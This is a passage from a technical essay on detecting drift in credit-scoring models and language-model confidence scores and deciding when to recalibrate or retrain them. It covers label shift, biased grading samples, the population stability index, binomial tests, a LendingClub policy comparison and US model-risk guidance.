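If the company shows users only answers with a probability of at least 0.80, an answer now needs an old value of about 0.91 to qualify.

This calculation assumes label shift, as in lending, which means that the scores of correct answers and the scores of wrong answers each keep their old distribution. The AUC depends only on these two distributions, so it can't change either.

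A fall in AUC therefore means that the assumption is wrong. In the extreme case, the new questions are on a subject where the model's confidence is uninformative, so the AUC falls to 0.5 and 65% of answers are correct at every score. The shift would still give some answers a probability of 0.79, which is too high, and others 0.38, which is far too low. After a smaller fall in AUC, the shift would usually err in the same directions, but by less. Correcting these errors requires a slope below 1, which takes more labels to estimate.

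The company can estimate the AUC from the same 100 labels, but only with a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05. If the old AUC was 0.80, the company would detect a fall to 0.60 but could easily miss a fall to 0.75.

An unchanged AUC doesn't prove label shift either, because a model update might raise the confidence of every answer without changing their order. The company can also check for this without more labels, by applying the shift to all its recent answers and seeing whether the new probabilities average about 65%. If they average 75%, the mix of scores has changed in a way that label shift can't explain. The company can then choose the constant that makes the average 65%, as a lender does when it adjusts an intercept to match a target default rate, but this relies on a different assumption about the drift.

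### When the labels are not a random sample

All of these label counts are for graded answers sampled at random from the workload. In practice, lenders see outcomes only for the applicants they accept, and companies often grade only the answers that users dispute or staff escalate.

The harm from this depends on how cases are chosen for labeling. If a company sends every answer with a score below 0.7 to a human and grades no others, its labels still represent the low-scoring answers accurately, because it chose them by score alone, but it learns nothing about the high-scoring ones. The bias is worse if the choice depends on something other than the score that is related to the outcome.

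Grading only the answers that users dispute gives a biased sample. Suppose 10,000 answers have a corrected probability of 0.90 and 8,500 of them are correct. Users dispute 20% of the 1,500 wrong answers and 2% of the correct ones, which gives 300 wrong and 170 correct answers to grade. Only 36% of the disputed answers are correct, compared with 85% of all the answers. An analyst who fitted a correction to the disputed answers would change 0.90 to 0.36. Collecting more disputes at the same rates would reduce the random error in that estimate but not the bias.

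In lending, the bias usually goes the other way. In the earlier example of applicants with the same credit score, 10% would have defaulted, but the lender rejected most of that 10% after interviews and saw a default rate of 4.3% among the borrowers it accepted. That rate is right for future borrowers as long as the lender keeps interviewing, but too low if the lender starts accepting everyone.

*Reject inference* is the lenders' term for estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved. The simplest version assumes that they default as often as accepted applicants with the same score, which here gives 4.3% again. A more cautious version assumes a higher rate, but even if the 60 rejected applicants default five times as often as the accepted ones, the estimate for all 1,000 applicants rises only to 5.3%, still far below 10%. The lender can't determine the right multiplier from its own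 records. Credit bureaus may show how rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders, although those loans may have had different terms.

The most reliable remedy is to accept a few randomly chosen applicants whom the lender would normally reject and record whether they repay. This is expensive, because many of those loans will default. The equivalent for a language model is much cheaper, since the answers already exist and the company only has to pay someone to grade a random sample.

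The company doesn't have to throw away the disputed answers. It can combine them with a random audit by *inverse-probability weighting*, which counts each graded answer in proportion to how many answers it represents. In the example, the company grades all 470 disputed answers, and each counts once. It also grades 200 of the other 9,530, chosen at random, and each of those counts 47.65 times. If 175 of the 200 are correct, the estimated accuracy is

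$$\frac{170\times 1+175\times 47.65}{10{,}000}\approx 85\%$$

The same weights can also be used to fit Platt scaling or isotonic regression. The standard error here is about 2.2 points, slightly lower than the 2.5 points from 200 random answers alone.

The method works only if every answer had a known chance above zero of being graded. If nobody ever audits answers in Portuguese, for example, reweighting the graded answers cannot make up for the missing Portuguese ones.

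A company can also deliberately sample some answers at a higher rate than others. In the earlier example of saturated scores, only 5% of answers had a score of 0.60, and the rest had 0.95. A random sample of 100 would include about five of the low-scoring answers. Sampling 50 from each group instead would cut the standard error at the low score from about 22 percentage points to 7. The ad-click results also suggest spreading the sample over several days instead of grading 100 answers from one afternoon.

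### Estimating the new accuracy from scores

If a company has no new labels but is willing to assume label shift, it can estimate the new accuracy from the scores alone. Lipton and colleagues, who gave the pneumonia example, proposed a method that needs only a cut-off. From old labelled data, the analyst measures how often correct answers exceed the cut-off ($t$) and how often wrong ones do ($f$). If a share $r$ of the new answers exceeds it, the new accuracy is

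$$q=\frac{r-f}{t-f}$$

The formula gives an accuracy of 28% for the earlier model with only high and low scores, where $t$ is 64%, $f$ is 17% and $r$ is 30%.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published an older method in 2002 that uses every value of the score. (Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, lists it as Expectation Maximization for Quantification.) It repeats two steps:

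1. Correct all the new scores with the odds shift, using the current estimate of accuracy.
2. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the next estimate.

In the same example, a high score originally meant a 90% probability of being correct, a low score meant 50%, and overall accuracy was 70%. Averaging these probabilities over the new answers, 30% of which have high scores, gives a first accuracy estimate of 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62%. Adjusting the odds for the drop from 70% to 62% lowers the two probabilities to 86% and 41%, which average 55%. The next round gives 49%, and the estimates eventually settle at 28%. This method needs well-calibrated old scores, but the cut-off method does not, as long as correct and wrong answers exceed the cut-off at different rates.

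Both methods become imprecise when the score separates correct and wrong answers poorly. In the example, 1,000 unlabelled answers give a standard error of about 3 points, as precise as about 220 labels. Now suppose the scores are saturated, and 97% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones exceed the cut-off. The denominator is then only 0.07, and any random error in the share of high scores becomes 14 times as large in the estimate. At an accuracy of 65%, 1,000 unlabelled answers would be worth only about 22 labels. (Both figures assume that the analyst knows the old rates exactly.)

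The bigger danger is that the label-shift assumption is wrong. In the example, the methods estimate 28% accuracy whether or not label shift holds, but the true accuracy would be 62% under covariate shift with a sufficient score. A random sample of 20 labels would almost certainly show which figure is closer, because the two are 34 points apart and the sample's standard error is about 11 points. So a sample too small to fit a correction can still be large enough to reject a bad assumption.

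### Reweighting old answers

An analyst who believes that only the mix of questions has changed can reuse the old labels, giving more weight to old questions that resemble the new ones. This is simple when tasks fall into two known groups, easy and hard, but language-model prompts don't come in known groups.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the weights from the text of the prompts. Its method, DS-CP, converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an *embedding*), then trains a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. If there are equal numbers of old and new prompts, an old prompt with an estimated 80% chance of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and one with a 20% chance gets 0.25.

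DS-CP uses these weights to build prediction sets that should contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The standard method, *conformal prediction*, sets a threshold that the model's probability for the correct answer exceeded on about 90% of old questions. The set for a new question contains every answer whose probability is above the threshold. DS-CP does the same with weighted old questions, and adds a safety margin that grows when a few of them carry most of the weight.

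With the earlier weights of 0.375 for each of the 80 easy tasks and 3.5 for each of the 20 hard ones, a threshold aiming for 90% coverage has to cover about 93% of the weighted old answers. Without weights, it would have to cover about 91%.

In tests of DS-CP, 16 open models answered multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects. For each of the 272 ordered pairs of subjects, the threshold was set on one subject and tested on the other. For several models, the standard method's answer sets contained the correct answer less than 90% of the time in more than half of the pairs. DS-CP raised the median rate across pairs for every model. It helped most where the standard method fell furthest short and changed little where that method already worked. Its answer sets were somewhat larger.

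This is indirect evidence for recalibration, because the experiments did not produce corrected probabilities. The same weights could be used to refit Platt scaling, but the refit might not work as well, because a prediction set can allow for uncertainty by including more answers, an option that a corrected probability lacks.

DS-CP assumes that the model makes similar errors on prompts with similar embeddings, so it fails if two subjects have similar embeddings but differ in difficulty. It also can't detect that an answer has become outdated or that a provider has replaced the model, since the prompts may look the same as before. If no old questions resemble the new ones, reweighting the old ones helps little. DS-CP also needs a batch of new prompts, so it can't adjust to a single unusual question.

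### Predicting the correction from the questions

Few-shot recalibration trains a second language model to predict the correction from unlabelled questions. This can work because someone who asks several questions about abstract algebra will probably ask more, and a company may already know from old data how reliable its model is on algebra.

Li and colleagues built 20,000 artificial workloads from labelled questions by mixing subjects in random proportions, for example 80% biology and 20% history. For each workload, they calculated the accuracy of the main model's answers above each confidence level. The second model learned to predict these accuracies from 20 of the workload's questions, without answers. Training penalised overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates.

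The predicted accuracies are enough to work out a calibration curve. Suppose 90% of the 100 answers with confidence above 0.8 are correct, and 95% of the 60 with confidence above 0.9 are correct. Then 90 − 57 = 33 of the 40 answers in between are correct, or 82.5%.

The tests used new mixtures of subjects from MMLU and of text types and languages from XNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. These are the average ECEs:

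| Correction | PaLM2-Large, MMLU | LLaMA-65B, MMLU | PaLM2-Large, XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| One temperature for all mixtures | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.057 |
| Temperature from 20 labelled answers | 0.079 | 0.120 | 0.094 |
| Predicted from 20 unlabelled questions | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.045 |
| True curve for each mixture | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.011 |

The method performed best in all three comparisons but removed only a sixth to a third of the original error. It was more useful for choosing thresholds. On MMLU, Li and colleagues looked for a confidence level above which at least 90% of PaLM2-Large's answers were correct. The threshold from the predicted curve met this target in 85% of mixtures, compared with 64% for a single threshold based on all subjects together and 47% for thresholds based on 20 labelled answers.

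The 20 questions need no labels, but training the method takes thousands of labelled questions from other workloads. The method assumes that the model is as reliable on each kind of question as it was in the training data, so it can't detect a model update. Most of the tests used new mixtures of familiar subjects. In the one test on unfamiliar material, from XNLI, thresholds from the predicted curve met the 90% target in 74% of mixtures, and the single threshold did so in 63%. All the questions were multiple choice, and the two main models are several years old.

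### Agreement as a substitute for labels

A company can also replace correctness with something it can observe without a grader. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* describes BASC, a method that checks whether the model gives the same answer twice.

The analyst asks each of several hundred questions twice and records a 1 if the two answers agree and a 0 if they don't. The analyst then uses isotonic regression to predict these values from the first answer's score, treating them as labels. One pair provides little information about a single question, but if 70 of 100 pairs with similar first-answer scores agree, the corrected confidence for those scores is about 0.70. After that, each new question needs only one answer.

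Given enough pairs, the corrected confidence matches the rate of agreement, whatever the original score was. The proof does not cover correctness, so the remaining error is the gap between agreement and accuracy. This gap is large if the model often repeats the same mistake, as DeepSeek and Sonnet sometimes did on trivia questions.

Agreement was a useful substitute for labels in tests with nine reasoning models and five sets of mathematics and factual questions. Correcting token probabilities with it reduced their average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.197 to 0.069, compared with 0.051 for a version of the method trained with real labels. The corrected ECE was 0.045 on mathematics but 0.094 on factual questions, where models are more likely to repeat a mistake they have learned.

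Further tests applied the correction to data other than those it was fitted on. The tests across languages used a multilingual set of mathematics problems, for example fitting the correction on Romance languages and applying it to others. In the third row, the score comes from a small model trained to predict agreement from the language model's internal activations.

| Average ECE | Other languages | Other mathematics set | Other factual set |
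|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities, corrected by agreement | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Trained score, corrected by agreement | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 new samples per question | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The correction kept much of its benefit across languages. It made token probabilities worse when transferred between the two mathematics sets, as some transferred corrections did in the study by Ma and colleagues. It did not make the trained score worse there, but barely improved it.

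A company that notices a change in its workload can refit the old correction by asking the model a few hundred of the new questions twice. But this won't show whether agreement has become a worse guide to correctness. If users move from arithmetic to obscure facts, the model may repeat its mistakes more often, and the refitted confidence would then be too high. A small random sample of graded answers would show this, because their accuracy would be lower than the average confidence.

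## When should one recalibrate, retrain or leave the model alone?

A company should recalibrate its model when outcomes show that a new correction would make the probabilities more accurate. It should retrain when the scores no longer rank cases well enough. If the probabilities still match outcomes and the ranking is good enough, it can leave the model alone, even if the inputs have changed. These situations are hard to tell apart because the easiest forms of monitoring use only scores and inputs, not outcomes.

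### Drift statistics

Lenders commonly monitor a score with the *population stability index* (PSI). An analyst sorts cases into score bands and compares each band's share of cases in the fitting period, $e_b$, with its share now, $a_b$:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_b (a_b-e_b)\ln\frac{a_b}{e_b}$$

The index is zero if the shares are the same and positive otherwise. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means the scores are stable and a value above 0.25 means a major change.

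Take the earlier language model that gives only high and low scores, and whose share of high scores falls from 50% to 30%:

| Score | Share before | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Low | 50% | 70% | 0.067 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.169 |

A PSI of 0.17 suggests a moderate change in scores, but the analyst can't decide from it whether to recalibrate. In the earlier example, the same PSI was compatible with an accuracy of 62%, at which the old correction was still exactly right, and with an accuracy of 28%, at which it was badly wrong.

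The PSI can also be zero when calibration has failed. Suppose half of the answers still get a high score, but some of the model's knowledge is now out of date. Accuracy falls from 90% to 75% at the high score and from 50% to 35% at the low one. Every corrected probability is now 15 points too high, but the PSI is zero because the shares of high and low scores haven't changed. Something similar happened with US mortgages in 2007, when borrowers looked slightly safer on paper than the previous year's borrowers but defaulted more often.

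False alarms are common in small samples. Even if nothing has changed, the PSI averages about $(B-1)(1/n+1/m)$, where $B$ is the number of bands and $n$ and $m$ are the sizes of the two samples. With ten bands, 100 recent answers and a very large reference sample, this average is about 0.09, just below the first threshold. With 1,000 recent answers, it is about 0.01.

Statistics that compare inputs instead of scores have the same limitation. They are still useful for deciding when to collect outcomes, because they are available immediately and take almost no effort to compute.

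### Testing against outcomes

Once outcomes arrive, the simplest check is a binomial test. If $n$ cases have a corrected probability of $p$ and $k$ of them have outcome 1, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{k-np}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Among 100 answers with a corrected probability of 0.88, the analyst expects 88 to be correct, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The test raises an alarm at 81 correct answers but not at 82.

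The sample has to be large enough for the test to notice a change that matters. Suppose accuracy at this confidence level has fallen from 88% to 80%. The table shows how often the test would detect it, using the normal approximation:

| Labels at this level | 5% test | 1% test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43% | 25% |
| 100 | 66% | 46% |
| 200 | 89% | 77% |
| 400 | 99% | 97% |

(An exact binomial test with 2.5% in each tail raises an alarm only at 80 or fewer correct answers out of 100, and so detects the fall just 54% of the time.)

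These label counts are for one confidence level. If a fifth of all answers have that level, the analyst has to grade about 1,000 random answers to get 200 with it. Testing several confidence levels also produces more false alarms. Five tests at the 5% significance level have a 23% chance of producing at least one. Running each test at the 1% significance level reduces this to about 5%, but the chance of detecting the fall with 100 labels drops from 66% to 46%. Repeating a single 5% test every week on fresh labels would almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year.

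The analyst can use all the labels at once by comparing the number of correct answers with the sum of the corrected probabilities. This is the best use of a small sample if every level has moved in the same direction. It misses errors that cancel out, like those of the Laya model, which was overconfident on one type of question and underconfident on another.

The binomial test also assumes that outcomes are independent, but loan defaults aren't. The earlier portfolio had a default rate of 1.5% in good years and 4% in bad ones, with a long-run average of 2%. At that average, a bank with 10,000 borrowers would expect 200 defaults a year, and the test would accept anything from 173 to 227. But the bank would see about 150 in a good year and 400 in a bad one. A model calibrated to the long-run average, as the European capital rules require, would fail the test nearly every year, even if nothing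 is wrong with it.

### Is the error large enough to correct?

A statistically significant error may be too small to be worth correcting, and a correction based on few labels may do more harm than the error. A short calculation gives a rough threshold for when to make a correction.

Probabilities that are off by $d$ on average add $d^2$ to the Brier score. An analyst can estimate $d$ from new labels and subtract the estimate from every probability. If the estimate has a standard error of $s$, this replaces the $d^2$ penalty with an expected penalty of $s^2$, so the correction helps if the true error is larger than the standard error.

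The analyst has only an estimate of $d$, and sampling noise inflates its square to $d^2+s^2$ on average. The expected gain from correcting is therefore the squared estimate minus $2s^2$, so correcting is worthwhile if the observed gap is more than about 1.4 standard errors. With 100 labels and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 points and the threshold is about 6 points.

This threshold is lower than the 1.96 standard errors of a 5% test. It makes sense if changing a correction takes a few minutes, but a stricter one would be reasonable when each change needs a risk committee's approval.

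The calculation also assumes that the error lasts. By the earlier rule of thumb, a full correction gains nothing if half the error has gone by the time the correction is in use. Liu's ad-click errors often changed this much overnight, and recent ECE poorly predicted which corrections would do harm.

### Four policies on LendingClub loans

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compared four policies for maintaining a credit model. It used 1.35 million LendingClub loans made between June 2007 and December 2018, 20% of which defaulted. Rahman and Tabassum trained gradient-boosted trees on the loans made before 2010, then evaluated each policy on every year's loans from 2010 to 2018.

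The first policy never changed the model. The second kept the model but fitted a new isotonic regression every year to the previous year's loans. The third retrained the model every year on the previous three years, without a separate correction. The fourth acted only when certain triggers went off.

Rahman and Tabassum set the cost of recalibrating at 1 unit and the cost of retraining at 5. They measured instability by adding the average yearly changes in AUC and ECE, ignoring the direction of each change.

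| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean ECE | Yearly change | 95% interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.033–0.078 | 0 |
| Recalibrate yearly | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.036–0.118 | 9 |
| Retrain yearly | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.028–0.066 | 45 |
| Act on triggers | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.026–0.069 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration removed about a quarter of the calibration error. Retraining removed barely more and cost five times as much, but it also improved the ranking, which recalibration could not do. A lender that needs only better probabilities would therefore gain little from retraining.

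Retraining probably raised the AUC by more than most lenders could expect. The original model was trained on data from LendingClub's first two and a half years, when the company was small and the financial crisis was under way, so some of the gain may come from having more data. In the audit by Shoeibi and colleagues, training on newer loans raised the AUC by at most 0.016.

#### The trigger rule

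The fourth policy starts from a drift score for the inputs. For each numeric feature, such as income, Rahman and Tabassum took the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of this year's loans and those of recent years. For each categorical feature, such as the purpose of the loan, they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the categories have the same shares in both periods. The drift score is the midpoint between the averages of these two measures. It determines the action together with the model's latest ECE and AUC:

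| Drift in inputs | Latest results | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low (up to about 0.03) | Any | None |
| Moderate | ECE below 0.094 | None |
| Moderate | ECE 0.094 or higher | Recalibrate |
| Severe (above about 0.05) | ECE and AUC both acceptable | Retrain |
| Severe | ECE 0.094 or higher, or AUC 0.566 or lower | Retrain and recalibrate |

The rule triggered one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years. At the stated prices these cost 7 units, but Rahman and Tabassum report 12. The difference of 5 may be the cost of training the first model, which they did not include in the cost of leaving the model alone.

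A weakness of the rule is that it checks drift first. If the inputs stay the same while the default rate doubles, the drift score (PSI) stays near zero and the rule triggers no action, however large the ECE becomes. It would be safer to act on outcomes whenever they are available and use drift only as a reason to check them sooner.

#### How much the comparison shows

The triggered policy had the steadiest results, but its mean ECE of 0.032 was only slightly better than leaving the model alone. Rahman and Tabassum also report a variant of the rule with one recalibration instead of two. It had the same AUC, a lower ECE (0.026) and a lower cost, but they rejected it because its results varied more from year to year. A lender that cares about accurate interest rates would have preferred that variant.

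The evidence on steadiness is also weak, because the intervals for all four policies overlap and nine years give only eight yearly changes. Rahman and Tabassum obtained the intervals by drawing years at random, which puts distant years next to each other and exaggerates the jumps. That probably explains why the interval for the unchanged model lies entirely above the model's measured value. They describe this check as exploratory. When only changes for the worse are counted, yearly retraining was steadier than the triggered policy, at 0.014 against 0.017.

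They also chose the thresholds after seeing the results. They set the alarm levels for ECE and AUC from the unchanged model's performance over the same nine years. For the drift thresholds, they tried 69 combinations, which led to 23 different outcomes, and picked the steadiest one that cost no more than 15 units. A lender in 2010 could not have done this, and a rule chosen this way will usually perform better on the years used to choose it than on later ones.

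Rahman and Tabassum suggest that yearly recalibration was less steady because isotonic regression overreacts to noise in a single year of data. This is plausible for the early years but less likely for the later ones, since the 2016 loans alone number almost 300,000. One year may instead have been a poor guide to the next, as the previous evening was for ad clicks. A comparison with Platt scaling would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

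The most serious problem is that Rahman and Tabassum assume a lender knows by the end of each year how all of that year's loans turned out, which they acknowledge is a simplification. LendingClub's loans run for three or five years. At the start of 2015, a lender would know the final outcomes of all its three-year loans from 2011 and earlier, but not from later years, whereas the study's correction for 2015 uses loans from 2014. Data on a bad year would also reach the trigger rule several years late.

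A lender can shorten the delay by predicting default within 12 months instead of over the whole loan. Even then, at the start of 2015, the latest full year of loans with known outcomes would be 2013. The reported gains from recalibrating and retraining are therefore best read as what a lender could achieve if it learned outcomes much faster than it does.

#### The delay in retraining

Retraining also adds a delay. According to *The roles of short-term and long-term memory in credit scoring* (Sousa, Gama and Brandão, 2015), a bank can easily take 9 to 18 months to build and deploy a new credit-scoring model. Because the training sample often covers two or more years, the data are about three years old at best when the model is deployed. A new correction needs only recent scores and outcomes, so a lender can use one as a stopgap while it builds the new model.

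The lender also has to decide how far back the training data should go. Sousa and colleagues studied 16.7 million US mortgages from 1999 to 2013 and found that a short history works better during a shock and a longer one at other times. They recommend keeping both kinds of model. But a lender has to recognise the shock before it can choose between them, and recognising it again depends on outcomes that arrive late.

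### Triggers for language models

A company that uses a language model often knows about the most important changes before they happen because it makes many of them itself, such as rewriting a prompt, switching to a new model version or asking for confidence in a different way. It can therefore respond to these changes without waiting for a statistic to cross a threshold.

No published study has compared maintenance policies for a deployed language model, as Rahman and Tabassum did for loans. The responses below are inferences from narrower experiments:

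| Event | Response | Tested | Reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt template or way of asking for confidence | Fit a new correction | Corrections fitted under one prompt lost accuracy under another | Small edits may also matter |
| New model version | Fit a new correction | Corrections moved between different models sometimes did great harm | Successive versions of one model may differ as much |
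| Changed workload | Grade a new random sample | Corrections moved between tasks sometimes helped and sometimes did harm | How large a change should prompt new labels |
| AUC below what the probabilities imply | Replace the confidence signal | Signals for the same answers can differ widely in AUC | Switching after a fall will restore the ranking |

#### A new version or prompt

After any of these changes, the company should treat the output as a new score, even if it still looks like a percentage. The old correction was fitted to the old score, and a value of 0.9 may now mean something else. The company should also exclude labels from before the change when it fits a new correction, because they correspond to answers from a different version or scores from a different prompt. It should store the model version, prompt template and settings with every score so it can later tell which labels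 belong together.

Before switching to the new version, the company can run it on a stored set of recent questions, grade the answers and fit a new correction. This may take only minutes if the questions have reference answers. The company can also apply the old correction to the new answers and run the binomial test. If the old correction passes on a few hundred labels, the company may keep it, though a sample that small could miss a moderate error.

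A provider can also change a model without telling anyone. To catch this, the company can ask the model the same questions every day and compare the scores. The PSI is more informative here than on live traffic because the questions never change, so a shift in the scores larger than the usual random variation must come from the model or its settings. Vasilyev detected several unannounced changes in chatbots' judgements this way. The answers could still become less accurate while their scores stay the same, which the company could detect on these questions by grading the answers as well.

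#### A changed workload

A change in the workload is a reason to collect new labels before changing the correction. The company can track the mix of subjects, languages, prompt lengths and customers. When the mix changes, it can grade a fresh random sample to check whether the old correction still holds. If it doesn't, about 100 labels are enough to refit Platt scaling, as described earlier.

It isn't clear how large a change should prompt new labels. The PSI thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25 are conventions for credit scores, and nobody appears to have checked them against the calibration of language models. Changes in the share of each kind of question are probably a better guide than a single index. If a model is 20 points less accurate on legal questions than on others with the same score, and the share of legal questions at that score rises by 10 points, the correction will be off by about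 2 points, which is too little to justify a refit from 100 labels. If their share rises by 50 points, the correction will be off by about 10 points.

Answers can also go out of date when neither the workload nor the model has changed, so a company needs to keep auditing a small random sample. Grading 25 answers a week would give it 100 after four weeks and 200 after eight. If overall accuracy fell from 88% to 80%, a single test would detect the drop about two times in three with 100 answers and about nine times in ten with 200.

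#### A fall in AUC

If a model no longer ranks cases well, a correction can't restore the ranking, so a lender would retrain the model. A company that buys access to a language model usually can't retrain it, but it can change the confidence signal, for example from a stated number to a self-check or to agreement between samples. A company with an open model can also train it to state better probabilities, as Finlay and colleagues did. Changing the signal or the model requires a new correction.

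A lower AUC doesn't always mean the signal has deteriorated, though. Suppose 90% of high-score answers and 50% of low-score answers are correct, both before and after a change in the workload, but the share of high scores rises from 50% to 90%. The AUC falls from 0.74 to 0.65, even though every corrected probability is still right, because most answers are now in the high-score group and the score distinguishes between fewer of them.

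The company can separate the two cases by comparing the AUC among graded answers with the implied AUC, which is the AUC expected if the corrected probabilities were exactly right. In this example both are 0.65, so the signal is as good as before. An observed AUC of 0.55 would suggest that the signal has become less informative and that the company should look for another. But only about 14 of 100 graded answers would be wrong, so the observed AUC would have a standard error of about 0.065, and even a gap of 0.10 could easily be chance. With 400 graded answers, the standard error would be about half as large.

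While the company waits for labels, it can hide the confidence values from users or send more answers to human reviewers. This is safer than showing users a number that may be wrong, and it doesn't require the company to guess what has changed.

### What US regulators expect

US banks have supervisory guidance on when to act, but no numerical triggers. The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced guidance from 2011, and the three agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

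The agencies write that banks generally consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model when its performance differs meaningfully from what they expected. They leave the thresholds and the choice between these responses to the bank. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. European supervisors are more specific and call for a review at least once a year, using thresholds that the bank sets in advance.

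The guidance covers traditional statistical models and some AI models, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore applies to a credit model that outputs a probability of default, but not to a chatbot that states its confidence. For systems outside the scope, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies tell banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls.

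The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin published the same day, that the three agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. No such request appears among the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) up to 2 December.

The OCC published a framework for its bank examiners on 4 November, in which it calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) says the framework applies more to generative and agentic AI, since the April guidance already covers other models. Examiners may use it to review how a bank tests and monitors these systems, with stricter controls where a failure would do more damage.

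According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that banks assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. It also suggests basing the frequency of checks on how fast the system changes and how much the bank relies on outside models that the provider continuously updates. This is close to treating a new model version as a reason to recalibrate. But the framework creates no new requirements, so a bank that uses a language model's confidence still has to choose its own triggers for recalibration.
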